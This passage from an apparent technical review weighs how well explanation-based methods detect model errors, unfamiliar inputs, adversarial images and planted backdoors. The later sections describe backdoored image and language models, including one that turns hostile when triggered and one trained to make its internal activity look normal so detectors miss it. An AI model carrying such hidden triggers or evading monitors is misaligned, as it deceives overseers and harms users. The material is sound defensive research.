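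Wrong predictions tend to have larger explanations because they tend to lie closer to the boundary between classes. A linear model with two classes shows the connection. Let *d* be the margin by which the winning class's score exceeds the other's, and let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the effect of pixel *i* on that margin. The guarantee holds only if the worst permitted change to the pixels in *B* cannot use up the margin:

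$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in B} |w_i| < d$$

Suppose ε is 0.05 and each of 784 pixels has a weight of 0.1. With a margin of 3, up to 599 pixels can vary, and the explanation consists of the other 185. With a margin of 2, only 399 can vary, and the explanation grows to 385 pixels.

The same example shows how explanation size could add nothing to the confidence score. In this model the margin determines both. The score is 95% for a margin of 3 and 88% for a margin of 2, so anyone who knows the score can work out the size. In a neural network, a pixel's effect differs from image to image, so size could contain information that the score lacks, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

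Wu and colleagues compared average sizes on a very small MNIST network, which has two hidden layers of ten units each and classifies 93.76% of digits correctly. They also trained a second version partly on images they had altered slightly to cause mistakes.

| Training | Test images | Pixels needed, correct predictions | Pixels needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 177 | 399 |
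| Ordinary | Manipulated | 466 | 562 |
| With manipulated images | Ordinary | 128 | 311 |
| With manipulated images | Manipulated | 299 | 536 |

In every row, wrong predictions have larger explanations than correct ones, and on ordinary images they are more than twice as large. But the explanations for the first network's correct predictions on manipulated images had 466 pixels, more than those for its wrong predictions on ordinary images. A size threshold chosen for ordinary images would therefore reject many correct predictions on manipulated ones.

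These averages omit predictions that no permitted change to the image can alter, because no part of the image has to stay fixed to preserve them. For the network trained on manipulated images, such predictions made up 52.3% of correct predictions on ordinary images but only 2% of wrong ones. Passing one check of the whole image would therefore be a strong sign that a prediction is right, before any search for an explanation begins.

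To test detection, Wu and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions on MNIST, and the same numbers on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Explanation size alone gave AUROC values that they describe as "competitive" with the confidence baseline's. They also combined size and confidence in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new prediction as correct or wrong according to the most similar training examples. After training on 700 predictions from each dataset, it correctly labelled 82% of the remaining 300 on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB. Other types of classifier did about as well.

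Wu and colleagues report accuracy only for the classifier that combines explanation size with the confidence score, not for the same classifier with the confidence score alone, so it is unclear how much explanation size adds. With 300 test cases, the 82% also has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a modest gain could go undetected.

Testing on equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions also makes the detector look better than it would in normal use. If it catches 82% of errors and falsely flags 18% of correct predictions, then on a network that is 93.76% accurate, fewer than one in four flagged predictions would be wrong.

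Explanation size did better at spotting out-of-distribution inputs. Wu and colleagues gave another MNIST network 300 digits, 300 traffic signs and 300 photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, all in greyscale and the size of an MNIST digit. Explanation size separated the photographs from the digits with an AUROC of 93% and the traffic signs from the digits with an AUROC of 98%, both higher than the confidence baseline. This is better evidence than the error test, but the task is easy. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, and average brightness alone might distinguish them from photographs.

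VeriX+ is slow for networks this small. On a desktop-class machine, it took an average of 28 seconds per image for the smallest MNIST network and between 150 and 371 seconds for the networks that classify traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. The original VeriX was much slower, taking more than half an hour per image in the slowest case, but explaining 1,000 digits with VeriX+ would still take about eight hours. Computing the confidence score takes only one run of the network. Since the detector uses only the number of fixed pixels, not which ones they are, a faster estimate of how easily small changes alter the prediction might work just as well.

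### Adding up influence by type of word

An older study of language models, *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021), does isolate the contribution of explanations. Ye and Durrett trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than today's, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are words in a given passage. They then applied it to other kinds of questions. Their detector, which they call a calibrator, predicts whether each answer is right.

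LIME or SHAP first gives every word a score φ<sub>i</sub> for its influence on the answer. Most individual words would appear too rarely in a small training set to be useful, so the calibrator groups them by properties, such as their part of speech and whether they come from the question or the passage. For each property *v* it adds up the scores of the words that have it:

$$F(v, x, \phi) = \sum_{i:\, v \in V(x_i)} \phi_i$$

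Here *V(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the set of properties of word *x<sub>i</sub>*. If LIME gives "Eiffel" a score of 0.3 and "Tower" 0.2 in the question "Who designed the Eiffel Tower?", the sum for proper nouns in the question is 0.5. A sum near zero would suggest that the subject of the question had little influence on the model's answer.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses 500 examples to learn which sums go with wrong answers. For comparison, Ye and Durrett trained another random forest without the influence scores, using the probabilities of the model's top five answers, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the same word properties. They repeated the experiment over 20 random splits of the data.

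To score the detectors, they ranked the answers from most to least trusted and averaged the F1 of the answers accepted at each level of coverage. F1 gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. Better detectors have a larger area under the resulting curve, and a random ranking would give the model's average F1.

| New data | Random ranking | Confidence baseline | Forest without explanations | Forest with LIME |
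|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 68.0 | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 66.3 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

The explanations helped in all three cases, but only the gain on SQuAD-Adv was large. This dataset adds a misleading sentence to each passage, worded like the question but containing a wrong answer, so ranking answers by the model's confidence is barely better than ranking them at random. With LIME's influence scores, the quarter of answers that the forest ranked as most likely to be correct had an F1 of 92.3, about what the model scores on ordinary SQuAD questions. Without influence scores, the F1 was 82.9. SHAP gave similar but slightly smaller gains.

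On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which contain naturally occurring questions with no planted trick, confidence alone already identified wrong predictions well, and explanations added 1 to 2 points. The gain was fairly steady across the random splits, so it is probably real, but it is small for a method that runs the model many times on every question.

Errors on SQuAD-Adv mostly share a single cause, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the influence scores. Calibrators trained on SQuAD-Adv seem to have learned little besides that pattern, and they did about 4 points worse than plain confidence on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Calibrators trained on either TriviaQA or HotpotQA transferred to the other, beating plain confidence by a little over 1 point.

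Another experiment shows that comparing a calibrator only with the confidence baseline can exaggerate the benefit of explanations. Ye and Durrett took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and used it to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The calibrator with LIME reached 75.0% accuracy against 50.5% for confidence, but the forest without explanations reached 74.0%. The new task has only two possible answers, so knowing whether the model is wrong reveals the right one, and the forest had mostly learned to do the task itself.

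Anyone who can retrain the model might also find a better use for the 500 examples. Ye and Durrett used them to train RoBERTa further on SQuAD-Adv. The retrained model, using only its own confidence to rank answers, scored 92.7, compared with 83.9 for the calibrator. Retraining also scored higher on HotpotQA, 82.5 to 78.2, but slightly lower on TriviaQA. Explanation-based detectors of this kind therefore make most sense when a company lets users query a model but not access its weights, and charges little for each query.

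### Detectors that use named concepts

Users can learn little from pixel counts and sums over verbs about why a prediction is suspect. Several newer detectors use named concepts, such as "wheels" or "shaggy coat". They rely on CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, which can measure how well any phrase matches any picture.

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, propose a detector called ORCA. For a small dataset, GPT-3.5 suggests visual concepts for each category and the researchers select ten, such as "humps on back" for a camel. CLIP scores the image against every concept of every category, and ORCA ranks the results. If *K* is the number of concepts per category, the simpler version predicts the category *c* with the most concepts in the top *K*, and its confidence is that category's share:

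$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{number of top-}K\text{ concepts that belong to } c}{K}$$

If seven of the top ten concepts were camel concepts, the confidence would be 0.7. A second version gives higher ranks more weight, so the first of ten concepts counts about three and a half times as much as the last. In one example, an ordinary classifier answers "automobile" with high confidence when shown a photograph of a ship with a road in view. ORCA's top concepts mix car features such as "four wheels" with truck features such as "cargo area", which lowers its confidence.

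Nguyen and colleagues compared ORCA with three ways of classifying images with CLIP, each combined with three confidence scores. The closest baseline uses the same kind of concepts but averages their scores for each category and uses the ordinary softmax probability as its confidence score. With the stronger of two CLIP networks, the weighted version of ORCA had an AUROC of 80.9% on the large ImageNet dataset, against 80.8% for that baseline. On CIFAR-10 it scored 89.0%, slightly below the baseline's 89.3%. The difference was clear only on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images unlike most of CLIP's training data, where ORCA scored 77.6% and the baseline 73.9%. But plain CLIP with category names and a different confidence score reached 76.7% on that dataset.

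ORCA also accepts fewer confident errors than plain CLIP, but it still accepts many. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct ImageNet predictions, the simpler version of ORCA accepted 69% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% for plain CLIP. Each method also makes its own predictions, so the methods aren't being tested on the same errors. On EuroSAT, for example, ORCA classified 50% of images correctly and plain CLIP 41%. The results support ORCA as a whole system on unusual images, but they don't isolate the value of explaining a fixed model.

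In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) start from a fixed model, a ResNet18 image classifier with ten categories. They fit a linear map from the network's internal representation to CLIP's, so that they can compare the network's representation of an image with phrases. For each pair of 18 concepts, such as "metallic" and "ears", they record whether the first matches the image better than the second. The results form an 18-by-18 grid, which they call a semantic heatmap.

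At runtime, the detector compares the new image's grid with two summary grids for the predicted category, one built from past correct predictions and one from past errors. It measures similarity as the number of cells marked in both grids divided by the number marked in either. If the new grid is more similar to the summary of errors, the detector flags the prediction.

The study's summary gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but the overall result for misclassified images is much weaker. The detector caught 16.3% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the correct predictions, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, close to guessing. In single categories it caught 50% to 100% of the errors, which is hard to reconcile with the total. These category figures also mean little on their own, because each is based on about four errors. ResNet18 made only 163 errors on 5,000 test images,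 and Hu and colleagues used three quarters of them to build the grids. They attribute the weak overall result to this shortage of errors.

Hu and colleagues report no result for the confidence baseline. Judging by their figures, another strong alternative would be to flag every input on which ResNet18 and CLIP disagree. CLIP alone classified 98.79% of the test images correctly, including 145 of the 163 that ResNet18 got wrong, so this method would catch at least 89% of the errors and raise false alarms on only about 1% of the correct predictions. Hu and colleagues reject it because CLIP takes too much computation to run on every input, whereas their map takes little. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but using the heatmaps instead sacrifices most of the ability to detect errors.

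*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) asks GPT-3 for a list of visual attributes of each category. It then trains a second classifier, which takes the original network's early features and learns to match its output to CLIP's representation of those attributes. This is meant to make the second classifier rely on attributes such as whiskers and snouts instead of accidental features such as the background. The more the two networks' output probabilities differ, the more suspect the original prediction is.

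The study measures detection by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing, and allows for unequal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. On CIFAR-100, where training and test images come from the same source, DECIDER raised the coefficient only from 0.514, for the best confidence-type score, to 0.529. The coefficient rose from 0.283 to 0.460 on Waterbirds, where the type of bird goes with the background in the training photographs, and from 0.343 to 0.553 on photographs of cats and dogs after training with more than three times as many dogs as cats. On the last two datasets, DECIDER also did better than a method based on disagreement among five ordinary networks trained from different random starting points.

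These gains are large enough to matter, and they occur where the original network has learned something misleading. However, Subramanyam and colleagues tried two ways of combining the attribute scores, and the better one varied between datasets, so a user would have to choose before knowing the result. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, averaging gave 0.493 but taking the maximum gave 0.374, hardly better than the best baseline's 0.368.

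The content of the attributes also matters. When Subramanyam and colleagues removed five attributes from each Waterbirds category, the coefficient fell from about 0.45 to 0.33, and when they added five from the other category, it fell to 0.34. Both results were still above the baseline. In their tests, CLIP's own answers worked poorly in place of the second network's, so the simple disagreement check that looks promising for ResNet18 would not work everywhere.

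DECIDER produces an explanation only after it has measured the disagreement between the two networks. It adjusts the weight of each attribute until the second network reproduces the original's prediction. The attributes that lose weight are those the original seems to have neglected, such as "thin whiskers" for a cat that it misclassified as a dog. This explanation may help a user, but it contributes nothing to the detection score. The gains come from the second network's extra knowledge from GPT-3 and CLIP, and outside knowledge of this kind can help even an ideal reasoner, so the gains are not evidence that explanations drawn from the original network reveal its errors.

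### Unstable explanations and ordinary uncertainty

Another approach measures how much an explanation varies rather than what it highlights. In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) start with an explanation such as a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class. They then produce contrastive heatmaps, each marking what led the network to predict that class rather than one other class, such as a bull mastiff rather than another breed of dog. The variance of these heatmaps at each pixel gives an uncertainty map.

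They reduce this map to two numbers. The first is its overlap with the original explanation. They reason that a prediction is less trustworthy if the network is uncertain about the regions it relied on. The second is the map's mean divided by its standard deviation, which is higher when the uncertainty is spread across the picture.

On 500 ImageNet pictures, the measure of spread was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones in all 24 combinations of six networks and four explanation methods, by roughly 6% to 26%. Overlap was higher for wrong predictions in 22 of the 24. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16, for instance, it averaged 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. Both exceptions involved Swin Transformer, the most accurate network tested. One exception, with a variant of Grad-CAM, depended on the threshold for counting a pixel as part of the map. Overlap was 14% lower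 for wrong predictions at the original threshold but 73% higher at a stricter one.

The pattern is consistent, but individual cases can overlap heavily even when the averages differ, so it doesn't establish how many errors a detector would catch. Some of the signal may also come from the confidence score. VOICE includes a rival class only if the network gives it a probability above 0.00001, so the output probabilities help determine which heatmaps enter the variance. Prabhushankar and AlRegib conclude that their numbers behave much like measures of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a model's limited knowledge. Their numbers and these measures rose and fell together as they blurred images or reduced the contrast. JPEG compression deviated most from this pattern.

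If explanations are unstable largely because the model is uncertain, we should be able to predict which ones will be unstable without computing them. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) found in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that this is usually possible. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from the variance among predictions, either across the trees of a random forest or across repeated runs of a neural network with some units randomly switched off. They then added noise to each input and compared how an explanation ranked the features before and after. They measured stability with Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, and ranges from −1 to 1.

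On three datasets of measurements of beans, rice and wine, the most uncertain predictions clearly had the least stable SHAP explanations. Mikriukov and colleagues then kept only the more certain half of the predictions and counted an explanation as stable if τ was at least 0.7. Of the remaining explanations, 99.6% were stable for beans, 100% for rice and 73.5% for wine. A similar relationship held for pictures of tomato leaves, where average uncertainty rose and average stability fell with each increase in noise.

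Uncertain predictions also had less faithful explanations. When Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values, the model's output changed much less for uncertain predictions than for certain ones. Uncertain predictions are more likely to be wrong, so a detector that depends on what an explanation highlights would get its least reliable explanations for many of the inputs it is meant to find.

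The uncertainty estimate also takes much less computation. For the neural network it took 50 runs, while LIME needed 5,000, and for a random forest it required almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. A detector based on unstable explanations should therefore have to beat a baseline that includes this kind of variance as well as the confidence score. Otherwise, it may be using a hundred times as much computation only to recover what a few dozen repeated predictions would have shown.

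Mikriukov and colleagues did not test whether the predictions with unstable explanations were wrong, so their results make it doubtful that instability adds much information about errors but don't rule it out. The wine data would be a good place to test this, because the labels are subjective quality scores and uncertainty varies less from one wine to the next. Uncertainty also predicts unstable explanations less well there than for beans or rice. In such a dataset, instability could contain separate information about errors, or it could be noise.

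## Using explanations to flag unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

VeriX+ did better against the confidence baseline at spotting photographs among handwritten digits than at finding misread digits. These are different tasks, because a model may classify an out-of-distribution input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate the difference with a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and 80.4% after moderate brightening. For 1,000 images of each kind, those rates give:

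| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original images (familiar) | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened images (unfamiliar) | 804 | 196 |

A detector that flagged every brightened image and no original would have an AUROC of 1 for spotting unfamiliar inputs, but only about 0.65 for spotting errors. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors, but 804 of its 1,000 flags would be false alarms. The two tasks overlap more as the images get brighter. At the strongest setting, the model's accuracy falls to 37.9%, so 621 of the 1,000 flags would be errors. Guérin and colleagues add that there is no objective level of brightness at which an image becomes out-of-distribution.

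The tasks also overlap more when the unfamiliar inputs belong to categories that the model doesn't have. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog, so every frog that a detector flags is a real error. But the detector could catch every frog and still miss every dog that the model mistakes for a cat. Most benchmarks for image detectors use new categories, so they don't measure how many ordinary mistakes a detector catches.

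Which detector does better can depend on how the task is defined. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares the confidence baseline with GradNorm, which uses the size of a network's gradients. The measure is FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar. The confidence baseline did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all of ImageNet's validation images counted as familiar, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. The confidence baseline tends to give misclassified familiar images low scores, which counts against it in the first comparison even though a user would want those images to score low.

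Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors confuse uncertainty with unfamiliarity. A model may be uncertain about a familiar image because the image falls between two categories. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), researchers still mostly evaluate the detection of wrong predictions separately from the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

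### Abnormal gradients

Heatmaps for unfamiliar images often look meaningless, and *GAIA* (2023) uses this to detect them. Like Grad-CAM, it computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every cell of the network's internal feature maps. Far fewer of these gradients are exactly zero for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, where the many zeros mean that the score depends on only part of each map.

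One version, GAIA-Z, measures this directly. For feature map *k* in layer *l*, with width *W* and height *H*, it computes the share of cells whose gradient is not zero:

$$a_{lk} = \frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|$$

Here *S<sub>c</sub>* is the score of the predicted class and *A<sup>kl</sup><sub>ij</sub>* is the value in one cell. GAIA-Z then combines the shares from all the maps into a single score:

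$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\sum_{l,k} a_{lk}^2}$$

With only two maps, shares of 0.3 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.5, and shares of 0.6 and 0.8 would give 1. A higher score means the input is more likely to be unfamiliar. The method needs no extra training and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The other version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient in each map, which is the weight Grad-CAM would give the map. Unfamiliar images tend to produce noisier and more extreme weights. GAIA-A combines the gradients for all classes and divides each map's average by the square root of the average gradient at the network's last feature map. The division helps because the two averages move in opposite directions for unfamiliar images.

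These changes account for much of GAIA-A's success. Its average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.92, but fell to 0.78 when the calculation used only the predicted class. That simpler version is closest to the explanation a person would see, and it did no better than the confidence baseline, which scored 0.79.

The *GAIA* paper reports these average AUROC values for separating familiar images from four or five sets of unfamiliar ones:

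| Familiar images and network | Confidence baseline | Best rival in 2023 | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

GAIA-Z beats the confidence baseline by so much on CIFAR-100 that the gradients must contain information about unfamiliarity that the confidence score lacks. On ImageNet, another method, ASH, did better than both versions of GAIA, though according to the paper it needs careful tuning. Which version of GAIA works better also depends on the network. With a different CIFAR-100 network, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 0.73 on one set of unfamiliar images, below the confidence baseline's 0.78, while GAIA-A reached 0.90. Both versions work less well on transformers, the type of network used in today's language models and many image models.

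*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) later reported a more serious weakness in GAIA. On a network pretrained on a large dataset and then trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-A's AUROC was 0.81 and GAIA-Z's was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the confidence baseline. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose features learned in pretraining suppress the irregularities that methods like GAIA depend on. GAIA is more competitive on networks trained from scratch, but starting from a pretrained network is now common.

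Their own method, GradPCA, reached 0.94 on the same network. It averages the gradients with respect to the network's parameters over the training images of each class, finds the main directions in which these averages differ, and flags a new input if too little of its gradient lies along those directions. A competing method that applies a similar analysis to the network's activations did slightly better, at 0.95. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, use how the gradient for the predicted class responds to small changes in an image. Its direction stays much the same around a familiar image, but the directions conflict around an unfamiliar one.

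### Manipulated images

Around 2019, several researchers tried to use feature attributions to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a model fail. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class:

$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here *x<sub>(i)</sub>* is the image without pixel *i*. The resulting scores were more spread out for manipulated images than for natural ones, as measured by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks push images into regions where the model's output is unstable.

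This simple measure failed when the attacker made the model confident in its wrong answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each pixel affected neurons in the middle layers, and trained a small classifier on the spreads to recognise manipulated images. On a CIFAR-10 network, this detector had an AUROC of 0.995 against a widely used attack, compared with 0.990 for the best of three earlier detectors. On one CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC was still 0.958, but with a limit of 1% false alarms the detector caught only 7% of the manipulated images, which would make it of little use where attacks are rare. The network had classified all the natural images in these tests correctly, so the results don't show whether the detector also catches ordinary errors.

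Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested how easily the prediction changes when the most influential pixels disappear. They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up a pixel's gradients along a straight path from a black image to the real one:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

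where *x′* is the black image. Their procedure ranks the pixels with positive scores and blacks out a small share from the top. If the prediction stays the same, it blacks out a larger share and tries again. The share at which the prediction changes is a measure of robustness, and a low value suggests manipulation.

The network's predictions mostly stayed the same for natural images under this test, but often changed for manipulated ones. On handwritten digits, for example, blacking out the most influential 10% of pixels did not change the network's decisions about unmanipulated images. The difference was larger for attacks that add a visible patch, such as an image of a toaster, because the patch contains most of the influential pixels.

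The masking test is essentially the comprehensiveness test from research on faithfulness, but here a changed prediction counts against the original prediction rather than in the explanation's favour. A set of manipulated images could therefore make an attribution method look unusually faithful.

Yang and colleagues found a wide spread of influence in manipulated images, whereas Jha and colleagues found that a few pixels had most of the influence. The difference may be due to the attribution methods and attacks they used, but it makes it harder to identify a single sign of manipulation. Someone who knows how any such detector works can also try to fool it and the model together.

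### Explaining uncertainty with concepts

In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) explain a model's uncertainty separately from its prediction to show what is unfamiliar about an input, which an unfamiliarity score alone doesn't show. In one example, a network classifies a white wolf as a Samoyed, a breed of white dog. The explanation of the prediction highlights a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, which seem to support the wrong answer, while the explanation of the uncertainty highlights a wolf's head, fur and legs.

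Their method has four steps:

1. It runs each image through the network many times with some units randomly switched off, and computes the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.
2. It fits two bell curves to the uncertainty values, one for certain images and one for uncertain images. The fitted curves give each image a probability of belonging to the uncertain group.
3. It cuts the images into patches and finds recurring visual patterns, or concepts, in each group. To do so, it approximates a table **A** of the patches' internal features by a product **WV**<sup>⊤</sup> with no negative entries. **V** holds the concepts and **W** records how strongly each concept appears in each patch.
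4. It varies the strength of each concept and measures how much this affects the probability from step 2.

Roberts and colleagues then used the concepts to decide which predictions to reject. They mixed images from ten ImageNet classes with unfamiliar images, which made up 40% of the total. Their best rule gave an image's uncertainty a positive sign if its strongest concept came from the uncertain group and a negative sign otherwise, then rejected the images with the highest values first. Over 20 runs, this rule had statistically significantly higher accuracy than uncertainty alone, measured on the remaining images and averaged over all rejection rates.

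This comparison comes close to measuring what the concepts add over the baseline. However, the method finds its concepts in the same batch of images it later has to reject, so it can learn what the unfamiliar images have in common, while the baseline can't because it scores each image separately. Much of the benefit also came from rejecting more unfamiliar images, so the experiment is weaker evidence that concepts reveal mistakes on familiar ones.

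Concepts also helped distinguish between kinds of unfamiliar input. Roberts and colleagues imagine a developer choosing images to retrain a dog classifier, where a new kind of object may be worth labelling but a badly blurred dog is not. They added 150 images of unfamiliar objects to 1,000 pictures of dogs and distorted a tenth of the dog pictures. A small classifier, used in place of a person, identified the concepts that represented distortion, and the method removed the images where these were strongest.

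On a scale where 100 is best, this method scored an average of 88.4 across six kinds of distortion, against 79.9 for the best of three uncertainty measures. Part of the advantage comes from the simulated person having seen examples of distorted patches. But that knowledge can't be used with a single uncertainty score, since a blurred dog and a new animal may both have high uncertainty.

### Unusual internal reasons

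A model can also produce an ordinary answer for an unusual reason. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in an image classifier, so that a small checkerboard in the corner makes it answer "aeroplane". It may give the same answer for a picture with wings and a picture with the checkerboard, but through different internal processes. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag the checkerboard case without first working out what either process is.

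These detectors need a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is known to work normally. They record some internal feature of the model on the trusted inputs and measure how far a new input departs from it. A standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here *a* is the model's internal activity on the new input, μ is the average activity on the trusted set, and Σ describes how activity varies across that set. Suppose two components of the activity vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. A departure of 5 from the average then adds ten times as much distance in the second component as in the first.

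In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of this kind. They trained two fairly small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test questions were hard and used new names, and the detectors had to pick out those with Bob-like names.

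No detector worked well for every model and task. Averaged over the detectors, the AUROC values for four of the tasks were:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Testing these detectors only on arithmetic would have badly misled a developer about their performance on the other tasks. The population questions were unintentionally flawed because the usual answer changed from "true" in the easy questions to "false" in the hard ones. But this flaw doesn't explain why the detectors worked on Mistral and failed on Llama. Johnston and colleagues also found that using many names instead of just "Alice" and "Bob" made detection harder on most tasks, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising the name.

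These experiments also separate an unusual reason from a wrong answer, because Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the correct result. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 where they would differ. The detector therefore detected the unusual process about equally well whether or not it caused a mistake. If the goal is only to find errors, every correct answer from Bob that the detector flags is a false alarm.

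Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, replace distance with a test of whether two inputs depend on the same parts of the model. The test comes from influence functions, which researchers usually use to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's parameters **w**, and records the loss ℓ, a measure of how badly each copy predicts a given answer. Since the correct answer is unknown for a new input *x*, it uses the model's original answer *ŷ*. The simplest score is the average correlation with the *n* trusted inputs *z<sub>i</sub>*:

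$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_{\mathbf w}\big(\ell(z_i;\mathbf w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;\mathbf w)\big)$$

An alteration that damages the model's ability to recognise wings will raise the loss on most images of ordinary aeroplanes. It should have much less effect on an image that the model calls an aeroplane because of a checkerboard. A low correlation between the changes in loss on an image and those on ordinary aeroplanes is therefore a warning that the model may be classifying the image for an unusual reason.

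Keenan and colleagues tested this on 25 combinations of backdoor attacks and image datasets. They rated each defence on a scale where 1 means it stops every attack without reducing ordinary accuracy and 0.5 means it changes nothing. When 5% of the training data contained the backdoor, their method averaged 0.93 and the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% did, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. They set each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which in practice would require knowing which inputs had triggered the backdoor.

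The results on language models are stronger. In one test, a model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The influence method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method and 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. The influence method also worked when the model had been trained to make its internal activity look normal.

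There is less evidence that it solves the problem Johnston and colleagues found. It separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but some of the older detectors could too, and the test questions in that case were no harder than the trusted ones. For detecting unfamiliar images, the version that scores each input separately was no better than the confidence baseline on CIFAR-10. On unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, for example, its AUROC was 0.87, against 0.88 for confidence.

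The method also takes far more computation than competing methods. It needed about 12 seconds per input for a language model with 2 billion parameters, while the others needed roughly 0.1 seconds. The trusted set can be small, since 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.99 in one test, but it has to be clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A developer must therefore know that the model reached its answers on the trusted inputs in the normal way, which is harder to check than whether the answers are correct.

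### Whether an alarm needs an explanation

Most of these detectors don't produce anything a person would call an explanation. GAIA-Z and ML-LOO compute the kind of scores a heatmap displays but keep only a count or a measure of spread, and the Mahalanobis distance doesn't relate the model's activity to any part of the input.

Johnston and colleagues' experiments include a more direct test of whether interpretable features help. On Llama, they replaced the raw activity with features from sparse autoencoders and counted how many active features had never appeared in the trusted set. This detector's average AUROC was 0.737, against 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activity. The two detectors also succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.99. These results give no reason to prefer the interpretable features for flagging inputs, though they don't prove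 that both detectors flagged the same ones.

Features based on cause and effect were somewhat more distinctive. Johnston and colleagues studied the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. They estimated how much the answer would change if each head took its average value. Detectors using these estimates did worse overall than those using raw activity, but they sometimes did better than chance where the others failed. Simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve detection. A better combination might, since the two kinds of detector differed more in where they succeeded.

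Explanations are more clearly useful after an input has been flagged. Someone then has to decide whether to reject the prediction, label the image for retraining or look for a backdoor, and a distance score helps little with that choice. Roberts and colleagues' concepts can distinguish a blurred dog from a new animal. The influence method could list the trusted examples that best match a flagged input, or show that none match well, though Keenan and colleagues did not test whether such a list helps people.

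## Predicting a language model's errors from its internal mechanisms

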